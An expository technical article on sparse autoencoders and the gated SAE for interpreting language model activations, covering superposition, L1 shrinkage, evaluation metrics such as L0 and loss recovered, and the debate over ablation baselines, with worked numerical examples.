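# Gated Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Language Models

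## What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long list learned from data. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, began applying SAEs to language models in 2023. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the gated sparse autoencoder in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) to correct a systematic error in the 2023 design.

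In 2025 and 2026, researchers used SAEs to detect concepts inside a model, steer its behaviour, remove knowledge from it and compare it before and after further training (reviewed in Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). Simpler tools can do better at a particular task. In one test of steering a model's output language, an SAE-based method scored 42.3, while a plain difference of average activations, applied at a different layer, scored 84.5 (discussed in Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*).

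### Activations and sites

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts that total into probabilities for the next token.

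The numbers a model computes as it processes a text are its activations. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations differ from text to text. An SAE works on the activations at one site, usually the residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output at a given layer. The choice of site affects what the SAE can find. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the residual stream holds information accumulated from all the layers so far, whereas an attention or MLP output contains what a single component contributed. Some studies use a slightly different site. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic, used the activations of the 512 neurons inside the MLP of a one-layer model.

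### Why single neurons are hard to read

Such a vector is hard to interpret one number at a time. Inside an MLP, each number is the output of one neuron, and most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they stand for more than one thing. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found a neuron in their small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

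There is even less reason to expect the individual coordinates of the residual stream to be interpretable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why with a thought experiment. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to the whole space and undo it in the weights that read from that space, the model behaves identically, but its individual coordinates are all different. The architecture therefore doesn't favour any one set of coordinates. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested this on a small open model and found the coordinates of the residual stream no more interpretable than random directions.

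The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that it represents more concepts than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active concept makes some others look slightly active too. If each input involves only a few of the many concepts, this interference is rare, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of what remains.

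Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. These results show that superposition can occur, but not whether large language models rely on it. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

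Polysemantic neurons do not prove the superposition hypothesis. Shi and colleagues note that if two neurons store two concepts along perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the neuron axes, then each concept will activate both neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a different counterexample, in which a single neuron can only fire or stay silent and there are four mutually exclusive concepts, each predicting a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a polysemantic neuron although nothing is in superposition. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue, however, that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition by an SAE would be useful even if the hypothesis were wrong and the model represented some things in another way.

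### The baseline SAE of 2023

Suppose that each activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions out of many. The task is then to find the directions and, for each input, the weights. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning. Even when the directions are given, finding the best sparse set of weights exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker method, the SAE, because it scales to billions of examples and because they worried that a stronger, iterative algorithm might recover information that the language model itself could not use. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the model can plausibly read whatever the encoder reads from an activation.

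Their design, the baseline SAE in what follows, consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, with n entries, and x̂ is its reconstruction. The vector f(x) has M entries, one for each of the SAE's hidden units, which are called latents (many papers say "features"). M is normally much larger than n. The encoder matrix W_enc has M rows and n columns, and each latent multiplies its own row of weights with the input. The bias b_enc, with M entries, shifts each result. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so each latent's activation is zero or positive. The decoder matrix W_dec has n rows and M columns. Its column i, written dᵢ, is the decoder direction of latent i. The latent multiplies dᵢ by its activation fᵢ(x) and adds the result to the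 reconstruction. Together the columns form the dictionary. The bias b_dec, with n entries, is a fixed centre that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two biases to minimise, on average over a large set of activations, the loss

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which here equals the sum of the latents' activations because none of them is negative. The coefficient λ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Its values are hard to compare across papers because some teams divide the squared error by n and others do not. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors.

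Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same design. They left out the decoder bias and used the transpose of the decoder matrix as the encoder. Sharing the matrix saves memory and gives each latent one direction instead of two. It did no harm on the residual stream, but on MLP activations more latents kept working when the matrices were separate. Later SAEs have mostly used separate matrices, as Bricken and colleagues did.

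### Three latents in two dimensions

An example small enough for pencil and paper shows the parts at work. Let the activation have two entries and the SAE three latents, with decoder directions of length 1 at 120° to each other, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues analyse:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Set both biases to zero, use the same three vectors as the rows of the encoder, and let λ be 0.1.

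The activation x = (2, 0) is twice d₁. Multiplying it by the three encoder rows gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU removes the two negative numbers, which are interference, and leaves f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), which equals x, so the squared error is 0 and the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Three concepts can therefore fit into two dimensions if they occur one at a time.

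When two directions are present at once, as in x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), the products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so f = (1.5, 0, 0). Latent 1 is 1.5 when it should be 2, and latent 2 is 0 when it should be 1. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), the squared error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.90.

An encoder with its own weights can do better. If latent 1 has the row (1, 0.58) and latent 2 has the row (0, 1.15), their activations are 2 and 1, the correct values, and the loss is 0.30. The new rows still handle the first input correctly, but they give worse results when latents 1 and 3 occur together, so the best choice depends on which combinations are common in the data. Bricken and colleagues observed a similar effect in practice, where latents with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that tilted away from each other, which reduced the crosstalk between them. No encoder can detect when all three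 latents should be active with equal strength, because their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were active.

### Why the penalty is L1, and why directions have unit length

Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active latents, whose average over inputs is called L0. Gradient descent cannot minimise this number directly, because it changes each weight according to how much a slight change in that weight would alter the loss, and a slight change almost never alters a count. In the first example, lowering the activation of latent 1 from 2 to 1.99 still leaves one latent active. The slope of the count is zero except where a latent switches on or off, and there the count jumps and its slope is undefined.

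The L1 norm falls from 2 to 1.99 in the same case. Under gradient descent, it pushes every active latent down with constant force, and a latent that contributes little to the reconstruction will go to zero. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the coefficient, they found a smooth trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, so the level of sparsity remains the researcher's choice.

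The substitution makes it possible to lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity. Doubling the length of d₁ to (2, 0) and halving the activation of latent 1 from 2 to 1 leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged, but it reduces the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1. Repeating this can bring the penalty close to zero. To prevent such rescaling, both 2023 designs hold every decoder direction at length 1. The simplest way is to reset the lengths after each training step. Bricken and colleagues got slightly better results by also removing, before each step, the part of the gradient that would have changed a direction's length. With unit directions, a latent's activation is also the length of the piece it adds to the reconstruction.

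### Dead latents and resampling

Some latents stop activating during training. If a latent's encoder row and bias give a negative number for every input, ReLU always outputs zero, so no gradient reaches the latent and gradient descent cannot revive it. Such a latent is called dead, and it wastes a place in the dictionary. On MLP activations, Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, but fewer than half the latents were active enough to interpret. This left fewer such latents than neurons, although the dictionaries were meant to have more.

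Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them. At four points in training, from step 25,000 to step 100,000, they looked for latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. For each one, they drew a random activation vector, strongly favouring those the SAE reconstructed badly. They scaled this vector to length 1 and made it the latent's new decoder direction. They set the latent's encoder row to the same vector, scaled to a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder rows, and set its bias to zero, so that the revived latent would at first respond weakly and disturb the others little. They also cleared the optimiser's running statistics for the weights they had changed. Resampling worked better than leaving the dead latents alone or giving them new random weights, but it caused sudden spikes in the loss, and training broke down if they resampled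 too often.

The number of dead latents also understates how many latents are wasted. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that activated on roughly one token in ten million, and almost none of these were interpretable.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used much the same recipe on larger models and still could not predict how many latents would stay live. They trained a series of baseline SAEs, each with 196,608 latents, on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. The share of live latents ranged from 3% to 99.9%. Two of the runs differed only in learning rate (0.001 and 0.00075), but about 3% of latents stayed live in one and 36% in the other.

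### The two jobs of the encoder

Rajamanoharan and colleagues distinguish two jobs that the encoder does. It detects which latents are active, according to whether each fᵢ(x) is zero or positive, and it estimates how strongly each active latent should contribute, by the size of fᵢ(x). Detection needs the L1 penalty, since without it the decomposition would not be sparse. But the penalty also causes errors in estimation, because the loss can fall slightly when the activation of a correctly active latent drops below its accurate value. This effect is called shrinkage. In the baseline SAE, each latent uses the same row of weights and the same bias for both jobs, so the penalty meant for detection also distorts estimation.

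## Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

An SAE usually reconstructs better when more of its latents are active, so accuracy means little without a figure for sparsity beside it. The usual figure is

L0 = E[‖f(x)‖₀]

where ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the active latents and E is the average over inputs. In the three-latent example above, the input (2, 0) activates one latent, and the input 2d₁ + d₂ activates two if the encoder has its own weights. Over these two inputs L0 is 1.5.

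Accuracy is harder to define than sparsity. It can mean how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation, or how well the language model performs when the reconstruction replaces that activation.

### Error in the activation

The first approach starts from the mean squared error,

MSE = E[‖x − x̂‖²]

which depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation and its reconstruction doubled in length, the MSE would quadruple, although nothing of interest had changed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, therefore divide the MSE by the error of a trivial method that always predicts the average activation μ. This ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained:

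FVU = E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − μ‖²]

Many papers report R² = 1 − FVU, also known as variance explained. An R² of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an R² of 0 means the SAE does no better than a constant prediction.

These measures give equal errors the same weight in every direction, but the language model's predictions may depend heavily on a direction that accounts for little of the variance, and hardly at all on one that accounts for a lot. Gao and colleagues compared several SAE designs on GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019, at an L0 of 128, and found that SAEs with the same normalised error damaged the model's predictions by different amounts.

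### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

To measure that damage, researchers run the language model on a text, replacing each token's activation x at the SAE's site with the SAE's reconstruction x̂. They run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text.

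Write CE(SAE) for this loss and CE(clean) for the loss of the untouched model. The simplest measure is the difference:

delta LM loss = CE(SAE) − CE(clean)

Gao and colleagues also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before and after the replacement, not just the probability of one token.

A rise of 0.3 in the loss is hard to judge by itself. Bricken and colleagues put it on a scale by running the model a third time with the activation set to zero, an intervention called zero ablation:

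loss recovered = 1 − [CE(SAE) − CE(clean)] / [CE(zero) − CE(clean)]

The 2024 gated SAE study used loss recovered and L0 as its two main measures. Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for an SAE that always outputs the zero vector.

### Drawing a Pareto frontier

Two SAEs of different designs are hard to compare if one is sparser and the other more accurate, because a different λ might have reversed this. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of each design with different values of λ and plot loss recovered against L0. An SAE is on its design's Pareto frontier if no other SAE in the series is better on one measure without being worse on the other. One design is a Pareto improvement over another if its frontier has better reconstruction at every level of sparsity.

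In practice, lowering λ does not always improve reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list eleven baseline SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, and only six form the frontier. These run from an L0 of 10.4 with 91.87% of the loss recovered (λ = 0.00012) to an L0 of 46.4 with 97.95% (λ = 0.00004). The other five had smaller values of λ, which should have made them less sparse but more accurate, yet the least sparse, with an L0 of 124.8, recovered only 97.69%. Most of the latents in those five SAEs were dead, whereas at least 88% were live in each of the six on the frontier. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the same study, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues attribute such reversals to difficulties in training. A frontier therefore depends on how well the individual runs went as well as on the design.

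### A worked example

The same results can be used to compare loss recovered at different sites, here with two baseline SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma-7B, one for the residual stream and one for the MLP output. The two differences come from subtracting the published losses.

| | Residual stream | MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 46.4 | 24.5 |
| Clean loss | 2.5426 | 2.5426 |
| Loss with the SAE | 2.8922 | 2.5678 |
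| Loss with the site set to zero | 19.5891 | 2.6881 |
| Delta LM loss | 0.3496 | 0.0252 |
| Rise in loss from zeroing | 17.0465 | 0.1455 |
| Loss recovered | 97.95% | about 83% |

The residual stream SAE raises the loss almost fourteen times as much as the MLP SAE, yet its score is 15 points higher. The clean model assigns the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 7.9%. This falls to 7.7% with the MLP SAE and 5.5% with the residual stream SAE.

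The difference in L0 doesn't explain this. Another MLP SAE at the same layer had an L0 of 43.2, close to that of the residual stream SAE, and it raised the loss by 0.0231 and recovered 84.11%. The percentages differ because the denominator is the rise in loss from zeroing the activations. Zeroing the residual stream removes the contributions of all the layers so far, whereas zeroing one MLP output removes only one of them. Zeroing this MLP's output raises the loss by 0.1455, less than half the increase caused by the "98%" SAE.

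### Zero ablation as a baseline

Zeroing the residual stream is a very weak baseline. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave each token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.5. Gemma-7B's loss is much higher than that when its residual stream is zeroed at layer 20. By the formula, an SAE that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still recover about 42% of the loss at this site. At layer 13, where zeroing raises the loss to 30.36, it would recover about 64%.

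When loss recovered is measured against zero ablation, an SAE's score also includes the effect of its decoder bias b_dec, a constant added to every reconstruction even when no latent is active. One of the baseline SAEs for the MLP output at layer 6 recovered 42.33% of the loss with an L0 of 0.2, which means that on at least four in five tokens no latent was active and the SAE returned only its bias.

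The obvious remedy is mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average instead of zero, so that a constant equal to that average scores 0%. The fraction of variance unexplained already uses this baseline. But mean ablation can fail too. For the attention output at layer 27, two SAEs with an L0 that rounds to zero recovered more than 120% of the loss, so the model predicted the text better with a near-constant output there than with the real one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to their data, which differed from the text Google had trained Gemma on. On their text, replacing this attention output with its mean lowered the loss, so a score based on mean ablation would have a negative denominator and be meaningless.

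### The compute-equivalent measure

Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI study, raised the objection to zero ablation in a comment on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' April 2024 announcement on the AI Alignment Forum. In his experiments, zero ablation had raised the loss so drastically that he doubted recovering 90% of the increase meant much. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by this standard, despite having only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities.

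Gao proposed measuring the damage in terms of training compute. We splice the SAE into the model, note the resulting loss, and ask how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model of the same family to that loss, as a fraction of the original model's training compute. Gao and colleagues applied this to an SAE with 16 million latents that they had trained on GPT-4's residual stream. The SAE scored 98.2% relative to zero ablation, but GPT-4 with the SAE in place had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

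Two of the gated SAE's developers replied to Gao on the forum, and neither defended zero ablation as a good baseline. Neel Nanda called it "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Arthur Conmy said the team had used zero ablation mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and because mean ablation requires choosing which data to average over. The team added the raw losses to the revised paper so that readers could rescale them.

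They were less sure about the replacement. Nanda liked the compute measure but thought it would be hard to get precise enough scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's training compute to its loss. Conmy objected that calculating the measure requires results from smaller language models as well as the SAE. Gao answered that small models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. Conmy also objected that the measure would not transfer between sites, because attention SAEs hurt the loss least and residual stream SAEs most. He later withdrew this objection because one could rescale the compute figure against a baseline, as loss recovered does with the loss. Gao thought any measure based on reconstruction would be hard to compare between sites, because some parts of a model hold more important information than others.

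Nanda's main defence was that the choice of baseline made no difference to the comparison in the paper. The algebra supports this for a single site. Let Δ be the delta LM loss and D the rise in loss from zero ablation, so that loss recovered is 1 − Δ/D. For a given site, model and evaluation text, D is the same for every SAE, and mean ablation replaces it with another constant. As long as both constants are positive, loss recovered rises linearly as Δ falls under either baseline, so both versions rank SAEs in the same order as −Δ. The compute measure is not linear in Δ, but a lower loss always corresponds to more compute, so it gives the same ranking.

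The defence does not cover claims that an SAE captures 98% of what a site contributes, or comparisons between sites, where D can differ by a factor of more than a hundred, as in the table. It also fails for averages over several sites, because changing the baseline changes each site's weight.

### What L0 leaves out

L0 is also imperfect because it ignores the size of activations. A latent with an activation of 0.001 adds as much to it as one with an activation of 2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that baseline SAEs tend to have many barely active latents, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. They acknowledge that pruning these latents after training would take little compute and might close some of the gap between baseline and gated SAEs.

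L0 is also an average, so the same value can describe very different codes. An L0 of 50 might mean that each token activates a different set of 50 latents, or that the same 50 are active on every token and carry little information about any of them. Real SAEs contain a few latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and found that fewer than 0.06% of the latents were active on more than a tenth of all tokens. These latents tended to be less interpretable than the rest. Even 70 such latents would add at least 7 to L0.

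L0 also doesn't reflect the size of the dictionary. Fifty latents chosen from 16 million can specify an activation far more precisely than fifty chosen from a thousand, so Gao and colleagues think it is unfair to compare reconstruction errors between dictionaries of different sizes. As an extreme case, they describe an infinitely large dictionary with a separate latent for every possible direction. It would reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would reveal no structure in them.

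### When L0 is too low

A lower L0 may not always be better at the same reconstruction accuracy, as plots of sparsity against reconstruction suggest, because training for extreme sparsity can produce worse decoder directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found an early hint of this when they discarded the encoders of trained SAEs and used a greedy search to choose decoder directions for each activation, which let them test a dictionary at any L0. When the search could use only 10 directions, dictionaries from SAEs trained at an L0 of around 100 gave better reconstructions than dictionaries from SAEs trained at around 10.

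Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) offer an explanation in *Sparse but Wrong*. An SAE limited to fewer latents than there are concepts in the activation can lower its error by merging concepts that tend to occur together. Their proof uses a case that we can check by hand, with two concepts whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The first concept occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. The SAE may activate only one latent per input.

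With a correct dictionary, which has one latent for each concept, the SAE reconstructs the first concept perfectly when it is alone. When both concepts are present, the SAE misses one, so the squared error is 1 and the average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the first latent instead points halfway between the two concepts, the SAE reconstructs the pair perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 when the first concept is alone. The average error of this incorrect dictionary is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, half that of the correct one.

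Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. In their larger experiment, 50 perpendicular directions occurred in correlated combinations, with 11 active on average, which they call the true L0. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so they could set L0 directly. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all 50 directions. At 18 it still learned many of them correctly, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of directions. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. A researcher comparing the two on sparsity and reconstruction would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

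A smaller experiment with five directions showed what the mixtures contain. The true L0 was 2, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. When one direction tended to occur together with the other four, the latents for those four took on some of that direction. When it tended to occur without them, they took on some of its negative. The damage was also hard to undo. In the 50-direction setting, an SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct directions, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

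### Choosing L0 for a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain a share of the same concept, their decoder directions will be more alike. They compute

c_dec = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents i and j

where the cosine is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. In the artificial data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly so when they squeezed the 50 directions into 40 dimensions, where they had to overlap. With only 25 latents, the best L0 fell to 7.6, the average number of active directions among the 25 most frequent. The right L0 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the data.

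Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small open models from 2024, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks in which a simple classifier detects a property of a text from a few latents. Many publicly available SAEs, including some for much larger models, have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

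The argument from artificial data is strong because it includes a proof and the right answer is known. The evidence from language models is more limited. It covers only a few layers of two small models, and for Gemma-2-2b at layer 5, c_dec was almost flat over a wide range of L0, so it could rule out a very low L0 but not identify the best one. There may be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2b seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

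The best L0 also depends on what the SAE is for. Gao and colleagues found on GPT-2 small that as L0 rose, detection of known concepts improved up to a point, but short text patterns became worse at explaining when a latent would activate. A researcher who wants latents with simple descriptions may therefore prefer a lower L0 than one who wants to detect concepts.

These results complicate any comparison based on frontiers at low L0, including the one for gated SAEs. Ten of the eleven baseline SAEs in the layer 20 sweep had an L0 of about 50 or less. The figure of 200 comes from other models and dictionaries and may not apply to Gemma-7B. But if Gemma-7B's true L0 is near 200, better reconstruction at low L0 could equally come from better mixtures or from more accurate directions.

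Finding a suitable L0 with c_dec takes a lot of compute because it requires training a series of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso discuss two alternatives. One, by Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024), selects the SAE that gives the shortest total description of the activations, but it can only compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it cannot choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size. The other, by Lee and colleagues (2025), sets the number of active latents separately for each input by adding latents until their combined length is close to that of the activation. It tends to give a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical.

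## Shrinkage under the L1 penalty and the first repairs

For a single latent, the amount of shrinkage can be calculated exactly. Let the activation x lie along the latent's decoder direction with a true strength of a, and let the latent's activation be f. Because the direction has length 1, the squared error is (a − f)², and training minimises

(a − f)² + λf

The slope of this expression in f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at

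f = a − λ/2

In the example Rajamanoharan and colleagues use, the true strength is 1 and λ = 1, so the best activation is 1/2. The accurate value, f = 1, has no reconstruction error but a penalty of 1. At f = 1/2, the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.5, which gives a lower total of 0.75. One latent is active in both cases, so the less accurate value does not make the representation sparser.

The same thing happens in the three-latent example. For x = (2, 0) and λ = 0.1, lowering f₁ from 2 to 1.95 reduces the loss from 0.2 to 0.1975.

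Wright and Sharkey (2024), who drew SAE researchers' attention to the problem in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, point out two consequences of the formula. First, every active latent loses the same amount, λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 10 becomes 9.5, a loss of 5%, while a strength of 1 is halved and any strength below 0.5 becomes zero. Second, the shrinkage does not depend on how often the concept occurs. If the concept is present on a fraction p of inputs, p multiplies the whole expression without moving the minimum. Both results assume that latents do not interfere with one another.

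### The Lasso and refitting

Since an activation cannot be negative, the full solution for one latent is

f = max(0, a − λ/2) = ReLU(a − λ/2)

Statisticians call this function soft thresholding. It sets small values to zero and moves larger ones towards zero by a fixed amount. A baseline latent can compute it exactly with an encoder bias of −λ/2.

Soft thresholding also appears in the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The penalty selects a few input variables and shrinks their coefficients, hence the name, which stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Finding the activations that minimise an SAE's loss on one input, with the dictionary held fixed, is a Lasso problem in which no coefficient may be negative.

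Wright and Sharkey cite a remedy from statistics. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2009) proposed using the Lasso only to choose the variables, then refitting the regression on those variables without the penalty. In the one-latent example, the first fit gives 1/2, which is enough to show that the latent is active. The second fit minimises (1 − f)² alone and gives 1.

The analogy with regression is limited because a regression's variables are fixed in the data, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary under the penalty. Refitting the strengths therefore does not correct any distortion the penalty caused in the dictionary's directions.

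### A measure of shrinkage

In a real language model nobody knows the true strengths, so researchers have to infer shrinkage from the reconstructions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ask what single number they should divide all the reconstructions by to bring them as close as possible to the original activations. This number is the relative reconstruction bias:

γ = the value of γ′ that minimises E[‖x̂/γ′ − x‖²]

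If γ is 1, no rescaling would help. If γ is below 1, the reconstructions are too small. To solve for γ, write s for 1/γ′ and expand the square:

s² E[‖x̂‖²] − 2s E[x̂·x] + E[‖x‖²]

Here x̂·x is the dot product of the two vectors. The minimum is at s = E[x̂·x] / E[‖x̂‖²], and so

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂·x]

Training code does not usually record the dot product, but twice the dot product equals ‖x̂‖² + ‖x‖² − ‖x − x̂‖². Substituting this gives a second form, which needs only the average squared lengths and the reconstruction error:

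γ = 2E[‖x̂‖²] / (E[‖x̂‖²] + E[‖x‖²] − E[‖x − x̂‖²])

For x = 1 and x̂ = 1/2, the first form gives 0.25/0.5 = 1/2, and the second gives 0.5/(0.25 + 1 − 0.25) = 1/2.

An imperfect reconstruction *should* be shorter than its input, so simply comparing the lengths of x̂ and x would overstate shrinkage. Suppose that x = (1, 1) contains two perpendicular concepts at strength 1, and an SAE reconstructs the first exactly but misses the second, so x̂ = (1, 0). The reconstruction has only 71% of the input's length, although the active latent has the correct strength. Stretching x̂ to the full length would raise the squared error from 1 to 1.17. The formula gives γ = 1/1 = 1, which correctly indicates no shrinkage.

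More generally, setting γ = 1 in the second form and rearranging gives

E[‖x̂‖²] = E[‖x‖²] − E[‖x − x̂‖²]

The average squared length of an unbiased SAE's reconstructions is therefore smaller than that of its inputs by exactly the average squared error. Rohin Shah, one of the gated SAE's developers, wrote that this was the main reason for defining γ instead of using a ratio of lengths.

### The error in the first formula

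The first version of the gated SAE paper, from April 2024, gave a different expression:

γ_old = √( E[‖x̂‖²] / (E[‖x‖²] − E[‖x − x̂‖²]) )

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, pointed out the mistake in a comment on Rajamanoharan and colleagues' forum announcement. In his example, x = 1 and x̂ = 1/2, and the expression gives 1/√3, or about 0.58, instead of 1/2. Rajamanoharan replied that he had mistakenly used the reconstruction error before rescaling, which is 0.25 here, as the last term. The expression would be correct with the error that remains after the best rescaling, which is 0.

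Marks also noticed that the paper treated scaling x̂ to match x as equivalent to scaling x to match x̂. The best scaling factors are reciprocals only if the vectors are parallel. If the vectors are almost perpendicular, both factors are close to zero. Rajamanoharan confirmed that the team had meant scaling x̂ to match x, and the corrected paper defines γ accordingly.

The correction changed the published values but not the conclusion. Substituting the correct γ into the old expression gives

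γ_old = √( γ / (2 − γ) )

γ_old and γ agree at 1 and stay close nearby. For example, a true value of 0.9 came out as 0.905. When γ is below 1, γ_old is always too high, so the first version understated the shrinkage of baseline SAEs. It still ranked SAEs in the right order, because γ_old rises whenever γ does. Baseline SAEs still have γ below 1 on the corrected measure, and gated SAEs still have γ close to 1.

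### Fine-tuning without the penalty

Wright and Sharkey's repair resembles the statisticians' refitting. They started from a result by Cunningham and colleagues on Pythia-70m, a small open model. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 with an SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

Wright and Sharkey trained a baseline SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of the model's six layers. The reconstructions averaged between 84% and 89% of the inputs' length in the first five layers, and 99.5% in the last. They took the missing length as a sign of shrinkage, but their ratio overstates the effect because any imperfect reconstruction should be somewhat short.

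They then gave each latent a learned scale, which multiplies its activation on the way to the decoder:

x̂ = W_dec (s ⊙ f(x)) + b_dec

The vector s holds the scales, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Wright and Sharkey removed the L1 penalty and continued training on 100 million tokens, with most of the SAE frozen. They tried six choices of which parameters to leave free. Three of these included the encoder's weights or bias, and all three sharply increased the number of active latents, since nothing now held it down. The other three kept the encoder fixed, so the same latents were active on each input as before. Averaged over the six layers, they had these effects:

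| Parameters trained | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in the rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Scales | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scales and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scales, decoder bias and decoder directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

As a control, they trained the original SAEs for the same number of extra tokens with the penalty still on. This reduced the error by only 0.2% and the rise in perplexity by 0.5%, so the gains in the table did not come from longer training.

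Scales alone account for about two thirds of the best result. Because they leave each latent's direction and the inputs that activate it unchanged, an existing interpretation of the latent should still hold. When the decoder directions were free to move, they changed little, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 between old and new directions. But even the best variant removed only a quarter of the rise in perplexity. Fine-tuning the decoder cannot help when the encoder misses a concept or activates the wrong latent. Wright and Sharkey suspected that such errors caused the shortfall in length that remained in the first five layers.

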